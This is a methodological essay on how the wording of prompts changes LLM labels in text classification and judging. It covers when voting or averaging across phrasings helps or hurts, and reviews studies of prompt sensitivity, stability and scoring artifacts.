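The two assumptions, independence and competence, are hard to satisfy together. Suppose 90 per cent of phrasings correctly label each text in one half of a collection, but only 40 per cent correctly label each text in the other half. A phrasing chosen at random is right 65 per cent of the time, so it seems to meet the competence assumption. But the phrasings are not independent across the collection, because they tend to fail on the same texts. For any single text, phrasings drawn at random from a large pool are independent, but the competence assumption fails because on half the texts a phrasing is more likely to be wrong than right.

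The table shows how a majority vote affects this collection. The last column gives the probability that two votes, each using a new random set of phrasings, produce the same label.

| Phrasings in the vote | Correct on easier texts | Correct on harder texts | Correct overall | Agreement between two votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 65.0% | 67% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% | 74% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% | 77% |
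| 21 | 100% | 17.4% | 58.7% | 86% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Averaging three phrasings is slightly more accurate than using one. As more phrasings are added, accuracy falls towards 50 per cent while agreement rises towards 100 per cent. Choosing an ensemble by agreement alone would therefore select the largest and least accurate one.

Yi Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives an exact formula for this pattern. If a share q of phrasings label a text correctly, going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the probability of a correct majority by

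C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]^(n + 1) × (2q − 1).

Two extra votes can change the result only when they overturn a majority of one. The sign of 2q − 1 determines whether accuracy rises or falls, and the smaller q(1 − q) is, the faster the changes shrink as votes are added. For the easier texts q(1 − q) is 0.09, and for the harder ones it is 0.24. Going from one vote to three therefore raises accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the easier texts and lowers it by 4.8 on the harder ones. Going from three to five raises it by only 1.9 points on the easier texts and lowers it by another 3.5 on the harder ones. Further votes add little on the easier texts but continue to reduce accuracy on the harder ones.

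The effective number of votes can be well above one even when majority voting barely improves accuracy. In this example, the correlation between two phrasings being right is the variance of q, the probability that a phrasing labels a given text correctly, divided by 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.0625/0.2275 = 0.27. Five phrasings are therefore equivalent to 2.4 independent votes, but their majority is right only 0.4 percentage points more often than a single phrasing. The effective number describes the variance of an average, whereas the accuracy of a large vote depends on the share of texts on which most phrasings are right.

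A collection can include some texts that most phrasings label wrongly and still benefit from voting. *Jury Theorems* describes a version of the theorem with a weaker assumption than competence on every case. It requires q to be any given distance above one half at least as often as it is the same distance below. Suppose q is 0.9 for half the texts, 0.6 for 30 per cent and 0.4 for 20 per cent. One phrasing is right 71 per cent of the time and a vote of five is right 76 per cent of the time. As more phrasings are added, the vote's accuracy approaches 80 per cent. The first collection fails the condition because it has texts at 0.4 but none at 0.6 to balance them.

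Experiments that repeated the same prompt show this pattern. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, a model that is now well out of date, on multiple-choice physics questions and found that the accuracy of the vote first rose with the number of calls and then fell. More calls helped on questions where the right answer was already the most common one and hurt on the rest. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined a model that checks coding work against lists of requirements. Over nine runs, the model was right more than half the time on 80.2 per cent of the requirements. On the rest, extra votes mostly made the wrong answer more certain. The split comes from the same nine runs, so chance may have put a few borderline requirements in the wrong group. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, on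 198 very hard science questions, voting made a correct answer less likely for 56.6 per cent of questions with one family of small models and 65.7 per cent with another. Most classification tasks are easier, so these percentages are probably not a guide to labelling posts.

With more than two labels, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. If 40 per cent of phrasings assign a bill to the correct policy topic and 30 per cent to each of two others, a vote over many phrasings will choose the correct topic. If the other 60 per cent all chose the same wrong topic, that topic would win. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that, as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of items for which the correct answer is the single most likely one. More varied answers therefore help only if they make the correct label the most likely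 one on more items.

Yi Liu proves that five answers per text in a labelled sample are enough to estimate the accuracy of a vote of one, three or five, but in general not of seven, however many texts the sample contains. Two collections of texts can produce the same pattern of five answers and still differ when the researcher adds more answers. The proof assumes that the phrasings are interchangeable draws from one pool. The result is a good reason to test an ensemble at the size the researcher plans to use.

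### When voting changes the prevalence

Majority voting can also create a bias that the individual phrasings do not have on average. Suppose that, in a collection of 100 posts, each of 40 posts is labelled "hostile" by 40 per cent of phrasings, and no phrasing labels any of the other 60 hostile. A single phrasing then finds 40 × 0.4 = 16 hostile posts on average. If human coders also find 16, all among those 40, the average phrasing gets the prevalence right. A majority vote across all the phrasings finds none, because no post is labelled hostile by more than 40 per cent of them.

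| Method | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| Mean share of "hostile" labels, any number of phrasings | 16% |
| Majority of 3 | 14% |
| Majority of 5 | 13% |
| Majority of very many | 0% |

The mean share of "hostile" labels is the average of the prevalences estimated with each phrasing. Using more phrasings makes this mean less variable without changing its expected value. A majority vote instead turns each post's 40 per cent into a yes or a no, and the answer is more often no as the number of phrasings grows. With enough phrasings, the ensemble misses all 16 hostile posts and gives an estimated prevalence of zero for this collection.

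Whether a majority vote gives a higher or lower prevalence than the mean share depends on whether more or fewer than half of the phrasings label the disputed posts "hostile". If 60 per cent of phrasings had labelled the 40 posts "hostile", the mean share would be 24 per cent, a majority vote of five phrasings would give 27 per cent and a vote of very many phrasings would give 40 per cent. The same problem arises if the researcher averages the answers and then applies a threshold. In the original example, with very many phrasings, a threshold of 0.5 gives a prevalence of zero and a threshold of 0.35 gives 40 per cent.

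The effect can also exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose 40 per cent of phrasings label one kind of left-wing post "hostile" and 60 per cent give that label to a similar kind of right-wing post. The mean shares differ by 20 percentage points. Under a majority vote of five phrasings the difference grows to 37 points, and under a very large vote it is 100, so every right-wing post is labelled hostile and every left-wing one harmless. If the human coders saw no difference between the two kinds of post, the very large vote would have increased the bias from 20 points to 100.

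The mean share is not always correct. If the coders found none of the 40 disputed posts hostile, the mean share of 16 per cent would be too high and the large vote would be exactly right. If they found all 40 hostile, both estimates would be too low, and the vote would be further off. The mean share preserves the phrasings' average bias, whereas voting can remove it, add to it or reverse it. For estimating prevalence, the mean share is usually the safer choice because its bias does not depend on how many phrasings the researcher uses. A moderator needs a label for every post and so has to use a threshold.

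### Which phrasings the average represents

The effects of wording cancel completely only if they average to zero across the chosen phrasings. Suppose five phrasings shift a hostility score by +6, −4, +1, −5 and +2 points. These shifts add up to zero, so they do not affect the average score. If the shifts were +6, +4, +1, +5 and +2, the average would be 3.6 points too high. Averaging does not make positive and negative shifts balance unless the researcher arranges this by counterbalancing the phrasings.

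Adding more phrasings of the same kind does not remove a shift they share. *Random Forests* notes that a large ensemble of trees settles on the average over the distribution from which the trees are drawn. The same applies to phrasings. If prompts written as questions raise the score by 4 points and prompts written as commands lower it by 4, an ensemble with equal numbers of each has no net shift. An ensemble with four questions for every command has a shift of (4 × 4 − 4)/5 = 2.4 points, whether it contains 5 phrasings or 500. A language model asked to paraphrase a question might well produce mostly questions.

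The division between common error and phrasing error therefore depends on the pool of phrasings. The first three phrasings of the immigration question all listed "hostile" before "not hostile". If every phrasing uses that order, any effect of the order is part of the common error, c. If half the phrasings use the opposite order, the effect becomes part of the phrasing error, d(i), and cancels in the average, even though the model has not changed.

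Researchers who average over phrasings have to decide what their set of phrasings should represent, because the possible wordings of a question don't form a definite population the way voters do in an opinion poll. The set could represent the wordings that others in the field would plausibly use, or the paraphrases that a particular model produces from one original. Two careful researchers who choose differently can each average over hundreds of phrasings and get different stable results.

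## Experiments that change only the wording

How much averaging can help depends on how much the labels change when the prompt is reworded. The simplest way to measure this is to reword the prompt, keep the texts and model fixed, and compare the labels. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, using GPT-4 to judge whether documents were relevant to a search query. Their best prompt agreed with trained human assessors at a kappa of 0.64 on 3,000 documents. Across 42 paraphrases of that prompt, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. For comparison, they calculate a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors on similar material.

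They could not tell from reading the paraphrases which would do well, but the differences were consistent across documents. In 989 of 1,000 random splits of the documents, the wording that did best on one half also beat the original on the other. But some of the paraphrases were not strict. In the original, a page scoring 0 "should never be shown for this query", while in a version that reached 0.72 it was just "no match", so part of the range may come from a changed definition.

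*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found that paraphrasing a prompt could change both a model's score and its rank among other models, and recommended testing models with many prompts. It proposed averaging a model's scores over a large collection of prompts to measure robustness, and comparing models using the best prompt for each when building a product.

*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2024) gives social scientists a routine way to check whether rewording a prompt changes the labels. A separate model paraphrases the researcher's prompt, closely at a low temperature and more freely at a high one. The annotating model labels the same texts under every version, and a program calculates Krippendorff's alpha, treating each version as a human coder. A second score comes from running the original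 prompt 30 times. Barrie and colleagues applied this to twelve labelling tasks, most of them political. They paired easier questions, such as which party a US senator's tweet came from, with harder ones, such as whether the tweet was populist. They recommend running the check before paying for human coding, since a low score suggests that the prompt or the concept needs work.

### Sensitivity and consistency

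An alpha for a whole collection does not show which texts are unstable. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, defined a measure for each text, which they call sensitivity. If p(c) is the average probability of label c over all phrasings and C is the number of labels, then

sensitivity = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) / ln C.

Sensitivity is 0 when every phrasing gives the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly spread. At temperature zero, p(c) is the share of phrasings that return label c. The immigration post, with three "hostile" labels out of five, has a sensitivity of 0.97, and a post with four "hostile" labels out of five has a sensitivity of 0.72.

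Their second measure, consistency, compares two texts that have the same human label. If p and q are the label shares for the two texts,

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|.

Suppose human coders labeled both the immigration post and another post hostile, and all five phrasings label the second post "hostile". The consistency of the pair is 1 − ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6. When sensitivity is well above zero, high consistency within a category means that rewording causes similar mistakes across the category, and a better prompt may fix them all. Low consistency suggests that the problem is the model or a category that combines different things.

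Accuracy can miss both problems. Two phrasings that each produce the right label for 80 per cent of posts may disagree on as many as 40 per cent, if their errors fall on different posts. Researchers can also measure sensitivity without human labels, so they can use it to pick out texts worth reading.

Errica and colleagues tested 30 wordings of a task that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. They used four models that are now old, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o. For Llama 3, the ten questions most sensitive to wording were all about dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?" The prompt had not said that dates belong in the "number" category, and only 51 per cent of the labels for these questions were correct. Adding a sentence that said so raised this to 86 per cent. The added sentence changed the instruction, and it worked because the instability came from a gap in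 the original prompt.

### Rewording compared with repetition

A label that changes after a rewording might have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, compare two models' answers to 500 requests. Rerunning the same prompt at temperature zero changed the result (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2 per cent of the requests. The overall score moved by only about one point, because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Changing the instruction to use new criteria that put accuracy first altered 26.9 per cent of the results, only modestly more than repetition alone.

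Repetition seems to matter less when a prompt asks for a bare label, as most classification prompts do. When Yorke's prompts asked for the verdict without reasoning, reruns differed on 2 to 7 per cent of requests. Those prompts also left out some other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not fully explain the result.

The broadest test of pure rewording, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), used 25 models to judge 880 items from datasets with human labels. To account for variation between repeated runs, each item went to a model four times, twice under each of two wordings. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with YES or NO as the permitted answers. *JudgeSense* measures the effect of rewording as the agreement between two runs of the same wording minus the agreement between the two wordings.

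| Task | Labels | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Judge whether a statement is true | yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Models from one developer tend to behave alike, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also calculated the uncertainty treating each developer as a single unit. By this stricter calculation, only the first two losses clearly exceed 2 points, the smallest effect they consider meaningful. They chose the 2-point threshold after seeing the first model's results.

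The loss is largest for coherence partly because a five-point scale has more boundaries to cross. Merging the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the loss from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most changes on the full scale were of one point. A researcher who asks for a hostility rating can therefore expect more changes than one who asks for a yes or no, but mostly small ones.

### Models from the second half of 2026

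Three of the 25 models have version names that date them to July or August 2026. The table shows how often each gave the same label twice.

| Model | Truth, same wording | Truth, reworded | Coherence, same wording | Coherence, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Flash (July) | 99.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July) | 90.0% | 88.8% | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 92.2% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 72.0% |

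Qwen shows the familiar pattern of little noise and a clear effect of wording on coherence. Rewording seems to have almost no effect on the two DeepSeek models, but only because their answers varied so often under the same wording, even at temperature zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret a result when agreement under the same wording is below 90 per cent, and they left the two DeepSeek coherence results out of the average of 18.1 points.

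Their formula for the expected change in agreement explains why. If p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities of label c under the two wordings, the change is

−½ Σ (p(c) − q(c))².

The first two phrasings of the immigration question gave "hostile" probabilities of 0.56 and 0.47. If the model draws its labels at random from these probabilities, rewording lowers agreement by only ½(0.09² + 0.09²) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. If it always returns the more probable label, the two phrasings never agree, and agreement falls by 100 percentage points. The change in wording shifts the probabilities equally in both cases, so a small drop in agreement in a noisy model is not evidence that wording is unimportant.

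The surrounding software can add noise too. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then through an agent program that sent the items in batches of fifty. The model's agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8 to 68.4 per cent, and the apparent drop due to rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4. A stability score therefore applies to the setup in which the researcher measured it.

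Models did not consistently become more stable with size across three Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The 25 models tested are mostly small or mid-sized and include none from OpenAI, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Changes that come from the scoring

Some apparent changes in a model's answers are errors in extracting those answers from its output. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models on five sets of questions and classification tasks, with five versions of each prompt. The first version gave an ordinary instruction, the second reordered it, the third added three worked examples, the fourth dropped the instruction, and the fifth changed the answer format. On school science questions, the fifth version asked the model to reason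 before giving the letter of its answer. Average accuracy for five models fell from 80 to 14 per cent, which is worse than guessing among four options.

The scoring program checked the first character of the reply, which was now usually the start of a sentence such as "Let us consider". Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same replies for a phrase like "Final answer: B", which brought accuracy back to 76 per cent. Having the model add a single letter at the end of each reply brought accuracy to 81 per cent.

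They excluded this version and measured robustness as the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy on the other four. On a two-label sentiment task, the gap was 3 percentage points for one model with 3 billion parameters, 50 for one with 7 billion and 92 for another of about that size. Across ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, size did not reliably predict the gap. Some of the prompt changes went beyond paraphrasing, so these figures do not isolate the effect of wording. The 92-point gap also looks suspicious, because it means the model was right at most 8 per cent of the time under one prompt, when guessing would give 50. That model was trained to reason before answering, so the scoring program probably missed many of its answers.

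Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. They tested seven models, all now old, with 12 prompt templates on six sets of questions, and compared traditional scoring with scoring by a language model. Traditional scoring either searches the reply for an exact answer or ignores the reply and checks which option had the highest probability as the model's next words. The other method uses a language model to judge whether the reply matches the correct answer.

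On the school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates under traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model did the scoring, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. Rankings of models also became steadier. For mathematics, a carefully built traditional scorer that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the language model's, which is good evidence that rigid scoring had caused the instability elsewhere.

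Individual answers can change even when average accuracy is stable. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. On 27 per cent of the questions, some templates produced right answers and others wrong ones. On the hardest science questions, the figure was 48 per cent. Scoring mistakes cannot easily explain these changes, because people checked the answers. However, the templates differed in more than wording, since some numbered the options instead of lettering them.

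Bellibatlu and colleagues add that a language model used for scoring may itself be sensitive to wording. Rigid scoring is unlikely to explain their own results, at least for coherence, because the permitted answers were the numbers 1 to 5 and no model gave an unreadable reply in more than 0.8 per cent of cases. The scoring by Hua and colleagues may still have been stable, because checking a reply against a known answer is easier than rating a summary. They also got nearly the same results with a second scoring model, though this changed the model and not the wording. Classifying posts is closer to the task in *JudgeSense*, since the model has no correct answer to check against.

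Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their study, which had a scoring problem. One prompt asked whether a reply contained errors, while the others asked whether it was correct, so "yes" had opposite meanings. The program therefore counted correct answers to both questions as a disagreement. These false disagreements were about equally common for every model, which revealed the mistake.

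### Prompts that leave too much open

Another explanation is that many studies of sensitivity used prompts that never state the task, as Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*. For example, a film review might be followed only by the word "Sentiment:", and a model may well continue with more text about the film. Researchers then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word, but these are often between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so a slight change can reverse their order.

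They compared ten such minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted labels, using older Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. For the basic version of Llama 3.1, full instructions raised average accuracy on film reviews from 69 to 85 per cent and lowered the standard deviation across prompts from 7.3 to 4.3 points. On multiple-choice exam questions, the standard deviation fell from 14.4 to 0.6 points. For the basic version of Llama 3.2, however, full instructions lowered accuracy on film reviews and raised the standard deviation from 5.1 to 11.9 points. Full instructions also did worse than minimal prompts on news topics for the basic models. Adding two labelled examples per category was the most dependable remedy, especially with models trained to follow instructions.

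Vague prompts therefore explain only part of the early evidence. Thomas and colleagues' prompt defined every score at length, and kappa still varied by 0.22 between paraphrases. Every prompt in *JudgeSense* stated the task and the permitted answers.

A prompt can also define its labels clearly but leave the concept vague. The coherence prompts in *JudgeSense* define 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent, but not the difference between a 3 and a 4. The date questions were similarly vague, and adding one rule removed most of the instability. "Is this post hostile?" is at least as vague, so some of the disagreement among its phrasings may be a sign that the codebook needs another rule.

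### Stable answers and correct answers

These measures of stability don't show whether the stable answer is right. In tests by Errica and colleagues, Llama 3 was less sensitive to wording when sorting scientific papers by field (0.04) than when sorting questions by type (0.13). But it was also less accurate on the papers, getting about 63 per cent right, compared with 85 per cent of the questions.

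The same gap appears in *JudgeSense*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a summary the same coherence rating under both wordings 83 per cent of the time, but matched the experts' rating only 45 per cent of the time. No other model matched the experts more often, and a program that always answered "4" would have matched them 35 per cent of the time. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends testing several paraphrases as a quick way to check whether a model codes reliably without a validation procedure. Such a test can show whether the coding is reliable, but it does not replace validation.

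Disagreement sets an upper limit on accuracy, because when two phrasings give a text different labels, at least one is wrong. If two phrasings agree on 85 of 100 posts, their average accuracy can therefore be at most 92.5 per cent. They could be wrong on all 85 posts where they agree, in which case their average accuracy would be 7.5 per cent.

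## Experiments that combine several phrasings

Rewording a prompt can change many labels while leaving accuracy much the same. When this happens, the phrasings make different mistakes, and a vote or an average should remove some of them. Subasic and colleagues tested this with five phrasings on a wide range of grading tasks, and Liu with twenty phrasings on two tasks. Neither compared several phrasings with the same number of repeats of one phrasing, so other experiments are needed to judge whether the variety of phrasings matters or only the number of answers.

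### Five phrasings of a grading prompt

Subasic and colleagues tested 33 pairs of a dataset and a question, such as whether a chatbot's reply was interesting or whether the evidence supported an answer. Five models judged the items in each pair under five phrasings, for a total of 825 conditions. Most of the models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old. At a temperature near zero, the labels from five runs of an identical prompt agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. Agreement among the five phrasings was much lower.

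| Question | Answer format | Kappa among phrasings, average of five models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply interesting? | yes/no | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| Is the reply good overall? | yes/no | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Is the reply specific? | yes/no | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Is the reply understandable? | yes/no | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| How correct is the answer? | 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
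| How well does the evidence support the answer? | 1 to 5 | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.90 |
| How much of a reference reply's content does the reply convey? | 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.54 |
| How good is the open-ended reply? | 1 to 10 | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.42 |

The eight averages have a mean of 0.40, but Subasic and colleagues report a steeper fall as their headline result, from 0.89 to 0.24. They also quote 0.21 for yes/no questions and 0.28 for rating scales, where the table gives 0.34 and 0.46. They do not explain the difference, but the lower figures may include disagreement between models as well as between phrasings. The mean of 0.40 is the safer figure for rewording alone, and it is still far below 0.89.

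A model that is stable on one question may be unstable on another. GPT-oss-120B had the highest kappa of the five models on correctness (0.85) and the lowest on whether a reply was interesting (0.15).

Subasic and colleagues also gave reworded instructions to ten human annotators, who rated 650 items, with at least three people per item. Their kappa was 0.80, which suggests that rewording affects people's ratings much less than models'. However, the annotators seem to have used only the set of prompts about how much of a reference reply's content another reply conveys, so the fairest comparison is with the models' kappa of 0.39 on that question. Annotators could also see the same item again under another wording, though never twice in a row, and might have remembered their earlier rating, which a model given each prompt in a fresh conversation could not do.

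The scale of the human figures is also uncertain, because Subasic and colleagues describe them as normalized to run from 0 to 1. If they converted the figures from a scale of −1 to 1, the 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60, which would halve the gap between people and models.

The study compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o on 400 examples, using five prompts for each task, to find out whether newer models are also sensitive to wording. The two models agreed at a kappa of 0.82 on objective questions, 0.68 on dialogue and 0.25 on summaries. These figures measure agreement between models, not between phrasings, so they are not evidence of how sensitive GPT-5.1 is to wording. Two models that never changed an answer after a rewording would still disagree if one were a stricter grader.

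A ranking of models can stay the same even when individual labels vary between phrasings. In a separate test, Subasic and colleagues used the five phrasings to rank four models by the quality of their output. On one set of everyday dialogues, every phrasing produced the same ranking, although ratings of open-ended replies had a kappa of only 0.28. On factual answers, where kappa was higher, 43 per cent of rank positions changed between phrasings, and one model's rank ranged from first to last. This is probably because the four models answered the factual questions about equally well, so small shifts in the scores could reorder them.

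### Which rule came closest to human scores

Three of the datasets have public human scores. The next table shows the correlation between those scores and the judges' scores, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original phrasing | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Best single phrasing | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
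| Most common of five answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average of five answers | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Consensus, or the average if there is none | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Consensus only | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that the consensus rule in the last row is best. But that rule appears to drop every item without a majority answer. Those items are presumably harder, so dropping them would raise the correlation even if no score improved. On Topical-Chat, restoring the dropped items with their average scores cut the correlation from 0.62 to 0.51.

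Only rules that score every item can be compared fairly. Among those, plain averaging did best on Topical-Chat and LLM-Arena, and consensus with averaging as a fallback did best on Upheld. It is unclear how reliable the Upheld result is, because the two rules have identical 95 per cent confidence intervals (0.48 to 0.62).

Averaging also beat the best single phrasing on all three datasets, by 0.05 to 0.10. This is a demanding comparison because a researcher without human scores would not know which phrasing was best. The best phrasing differed between datasets, and the original ranked third or fourth of five, though the gaps between phrasings were tiny.

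Taking the most common answer across phrasings did worse than the original phrasing alone on two of the three datasets. On a rating scale, this method discards most of the information. If five phrasings give ratings of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the most common answer is 2, but the average is 3.2. Averaging is the better way to combine ratings from several phrasings.

The gain from averaging is about the size that correlated errors would allow. Suppose that every phrasing's scores have the same variance, correlate with the human scores at c and correlate with one another at g. The average of k phrasings then correlates with the human scores at

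c / √(g + (1 − g)/k).

On Upheld, c was about 0.42. If g were 0.5, averaging five phrasings would give 0.42/√0.6 = 0.54, the value Subasic and colleagues found. An unlimited number of phrasings would give only 0.42/√0.5 = 0.59, so five would provide most of the possible improvement.

They also compared combining phrasings with combining models, and report that combining phrasings gave more reliable results. They show this in charts but don't give the numbers. The closer agreement may only reflect errors that one model repeats under every phrasing.

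The small classifier that predicts when extra calls are needed was trained on about 370,000 examples and flags 85 per cent of the items that need them. Subasic and colleagues report that using it recovers 86 per cent of the decisions that all five phrasings would have produced. That figure measures agreement with the ensemble, not with people, and it drops to 65 per cent on items without a consensus. Always using five phrasings for rating scales and one for yes/no questions is simpler and recovers 69 per cent on those items, but it takes about 4.5 calls per item.

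The advice to use one phrasing for yes/no questions rests on the finding that the original phrasing matched the majority on 94.7 per cent of these items. But kappa averaged only 0.34, so the high raw agreement may hide disagreement about the rarer label.

The original phrasing's 94.7 per cent agreement with the majority is also hard to reconcile with the finding that judgements were identical on only 32 per cent of yes/no items. If at least one of the five phrasings differed from the majority on the other 68 per cent, the average phrasing was in the minority on at least 68/5 = 13.6 per cent of items, compared with 5.3 per cent for the original. Either the original agreed with the majority unusually often, or judgements were counted as identical only when the models agreed as well.

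### Twenty phrasings on two tasks

Liu wrote ten formal and ten conversational phrasings for each of two tasks and ran them at temperature zero on GPT-4o mini and a small Llama 3.1 model, both now old. The first task was to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a number or an entity. The second was to rate the truthfulness of 1,200 statements on the fact-checking site PolitiFact's six-step scale, which runs from "true" to "pants on fire".

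On the question task, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 55 per cent with the worst phrasing and 81 per cent with the best. Llama's accuracy ranged from 39 to 76 per cent. Liu's introduction gives a range of 61 to 90 per cent, which does not match these detailed results. GPT-4o mini did best when the prompt told it to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer expected. It did worst when the prompt asked what kind of answer the questioner would expect. The prompts list the six categories without defining them, so some of the variation may come from vague categories, as it did when Llama 3 misclassified questions about dates.

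Liu found that GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different phrasings on about 71 per cent of questions. Liu then took majority votes over sets of phrasings. The majority labels from two sets of five phrasings agreed on nearly 90 per cent of questions, and those from two sets of ten agreed on 95 per cent.

Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the sets were drawn from only twenty phrasings and may overlap. Liu does not explain how the sets were formed, but two random sets of ten would share five phrasings on average. Two votes that each used all twenty would agree on every question, however much the phrasings disagreed.

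Overlap between sets of phrasings can inflate their agreement. Suppose that 60 per cent of all possible phrasings label a post "hostile", and so do 12 of a researcher's 20. If a coin toss settles ties, two votes that each use ten phrasings drawn at random from those 20 give the same label 67 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent if each vote uses ten new phrasings. Another research team would write its own phrasings, so the lower figure is the relevant one for replication. Random sets of five share only 1.25 phrasings on average, which makes Liu's figure of nearly 90 per cent the more trustworthy of the two.

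Liu also reports that voting across ten phrasings raised average accuracy by about 9 per cent. For GPT-4o mini, whose phrasings averaged 72 per cent, that would mean 78 per cent if the increase is relative, or 81 per cent if it is in percentage points. Neither figure exceeds the accuracy of the best single phrasing. But a researcher without human labels cannot identify that phrasing, so a vote that matches or nearly matches it is still useful.

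#### Stable and wrong

The PolitiFact results were quite different. Liu scored each rating by its closeness to PolitiFact's own, from 0 for the opposite end of the scale to 1 for an exact match. GPT-4o mini's average score was between 0.755 and 0.770 under all twenty phrasings, but the models chose the exact rating only about 30 per cent of the time. Liu calls this "stubborn consistency" and suggests that the models answer from remembered facts, which a change of wording does not affect.

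However, a model can score fairly high on closeness without distinguishing between statements. The sample contains 200 statements with each rating, so if the six steps are evenly spaced, a program that gave every statement the same middle rating would score 0.70, close to Llama's average of 0.71. Because closeness barely separates Llama from a constant answer, it is also unlikely to show much effect of wording.

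Exact matching gives weaker results. Pairs of phrasings agreed on 46 to 71 per cent of statements, so even the best pair agreed no more often than GPT-4o mini's average pair did on the question task. Agreement varied less from pair to pair than on the question task. This shows only that the pairs disagreed to a similar extent, though Liu takes it as evidence that wording has little effect. Agreement would not vary at all if every pair disagreed on half the statements.

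However, the models shared many errors. If each phrasing is right about 30 per cent of the time, two phrasings can agree on the right rating for at most 30 per cent of statements. A pair that agrees on 71 per cent must therefore give the same wrong rating to at least 41 per cent, and a pair that agrees on 46 per cent must give it to at least 16 per cent. Where most phrasings give the same wrong rating, a vote will too. Liu tested voting only on the question task, so its effect on PolitiFact is unknown.

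### Repeating one prompt or varying it

Running five phrasings takes five calls, which a researcher could instead use to run one phrasing five times. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that some of their improvement may come from repeated judging rather than from the different wordings. This is a serious possibility, because ordinary sampling can evidently produce as much variety as rewording. In their data, repeats of one prompt at a temperature of 0.7 agreed at a kappa of only 0.39, about the same as different phrasings at a temperature near zero.

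#### What repetition can do

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) measured the effect of repeating a prompt without rephrasing it. It used RewardBench 2, a test set for judges, in which each of about 1,750 requests comes with one good response and three worse ones. The judge scored every response from 1 to 10 and was right if the good one had the highest score. GPT-5.4 was right 71.7 per cent of the time with one run per response. Averaging the scores from eight runs at temperature 1 raised this to 81.5 per cent. Smaller models gained more (14.4 points for the middle size and 19.1 for the smallest), and three runs gave most of the improvement at every size.

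Much of the gain seems to come from breaking ties. Lail and Markham count any tie as an error, and averaging cut ties from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent of requests. If every tie was between the good response and one other, breaking ties at random would have raised single-run accuracy from 71.7 to 81.9 per cent without any extra calls. It would have raised eight-run accuracy to about 83.8 per cent, leaving an advantage of about 2 points instead of 9.8. Some ties probably did not involve the good response, so the true advantage should lie between those figures.

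Repetition helped less at temperature zero, where eight runs added 4.6 points. This fits the idea that sampling recovers information lost in a single whole-number score. For example, a model might give one response a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and another response a 7 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. Both would score 7 at temperature zero, but their averages over many sampled runs would approach 7.4 and 7.1.

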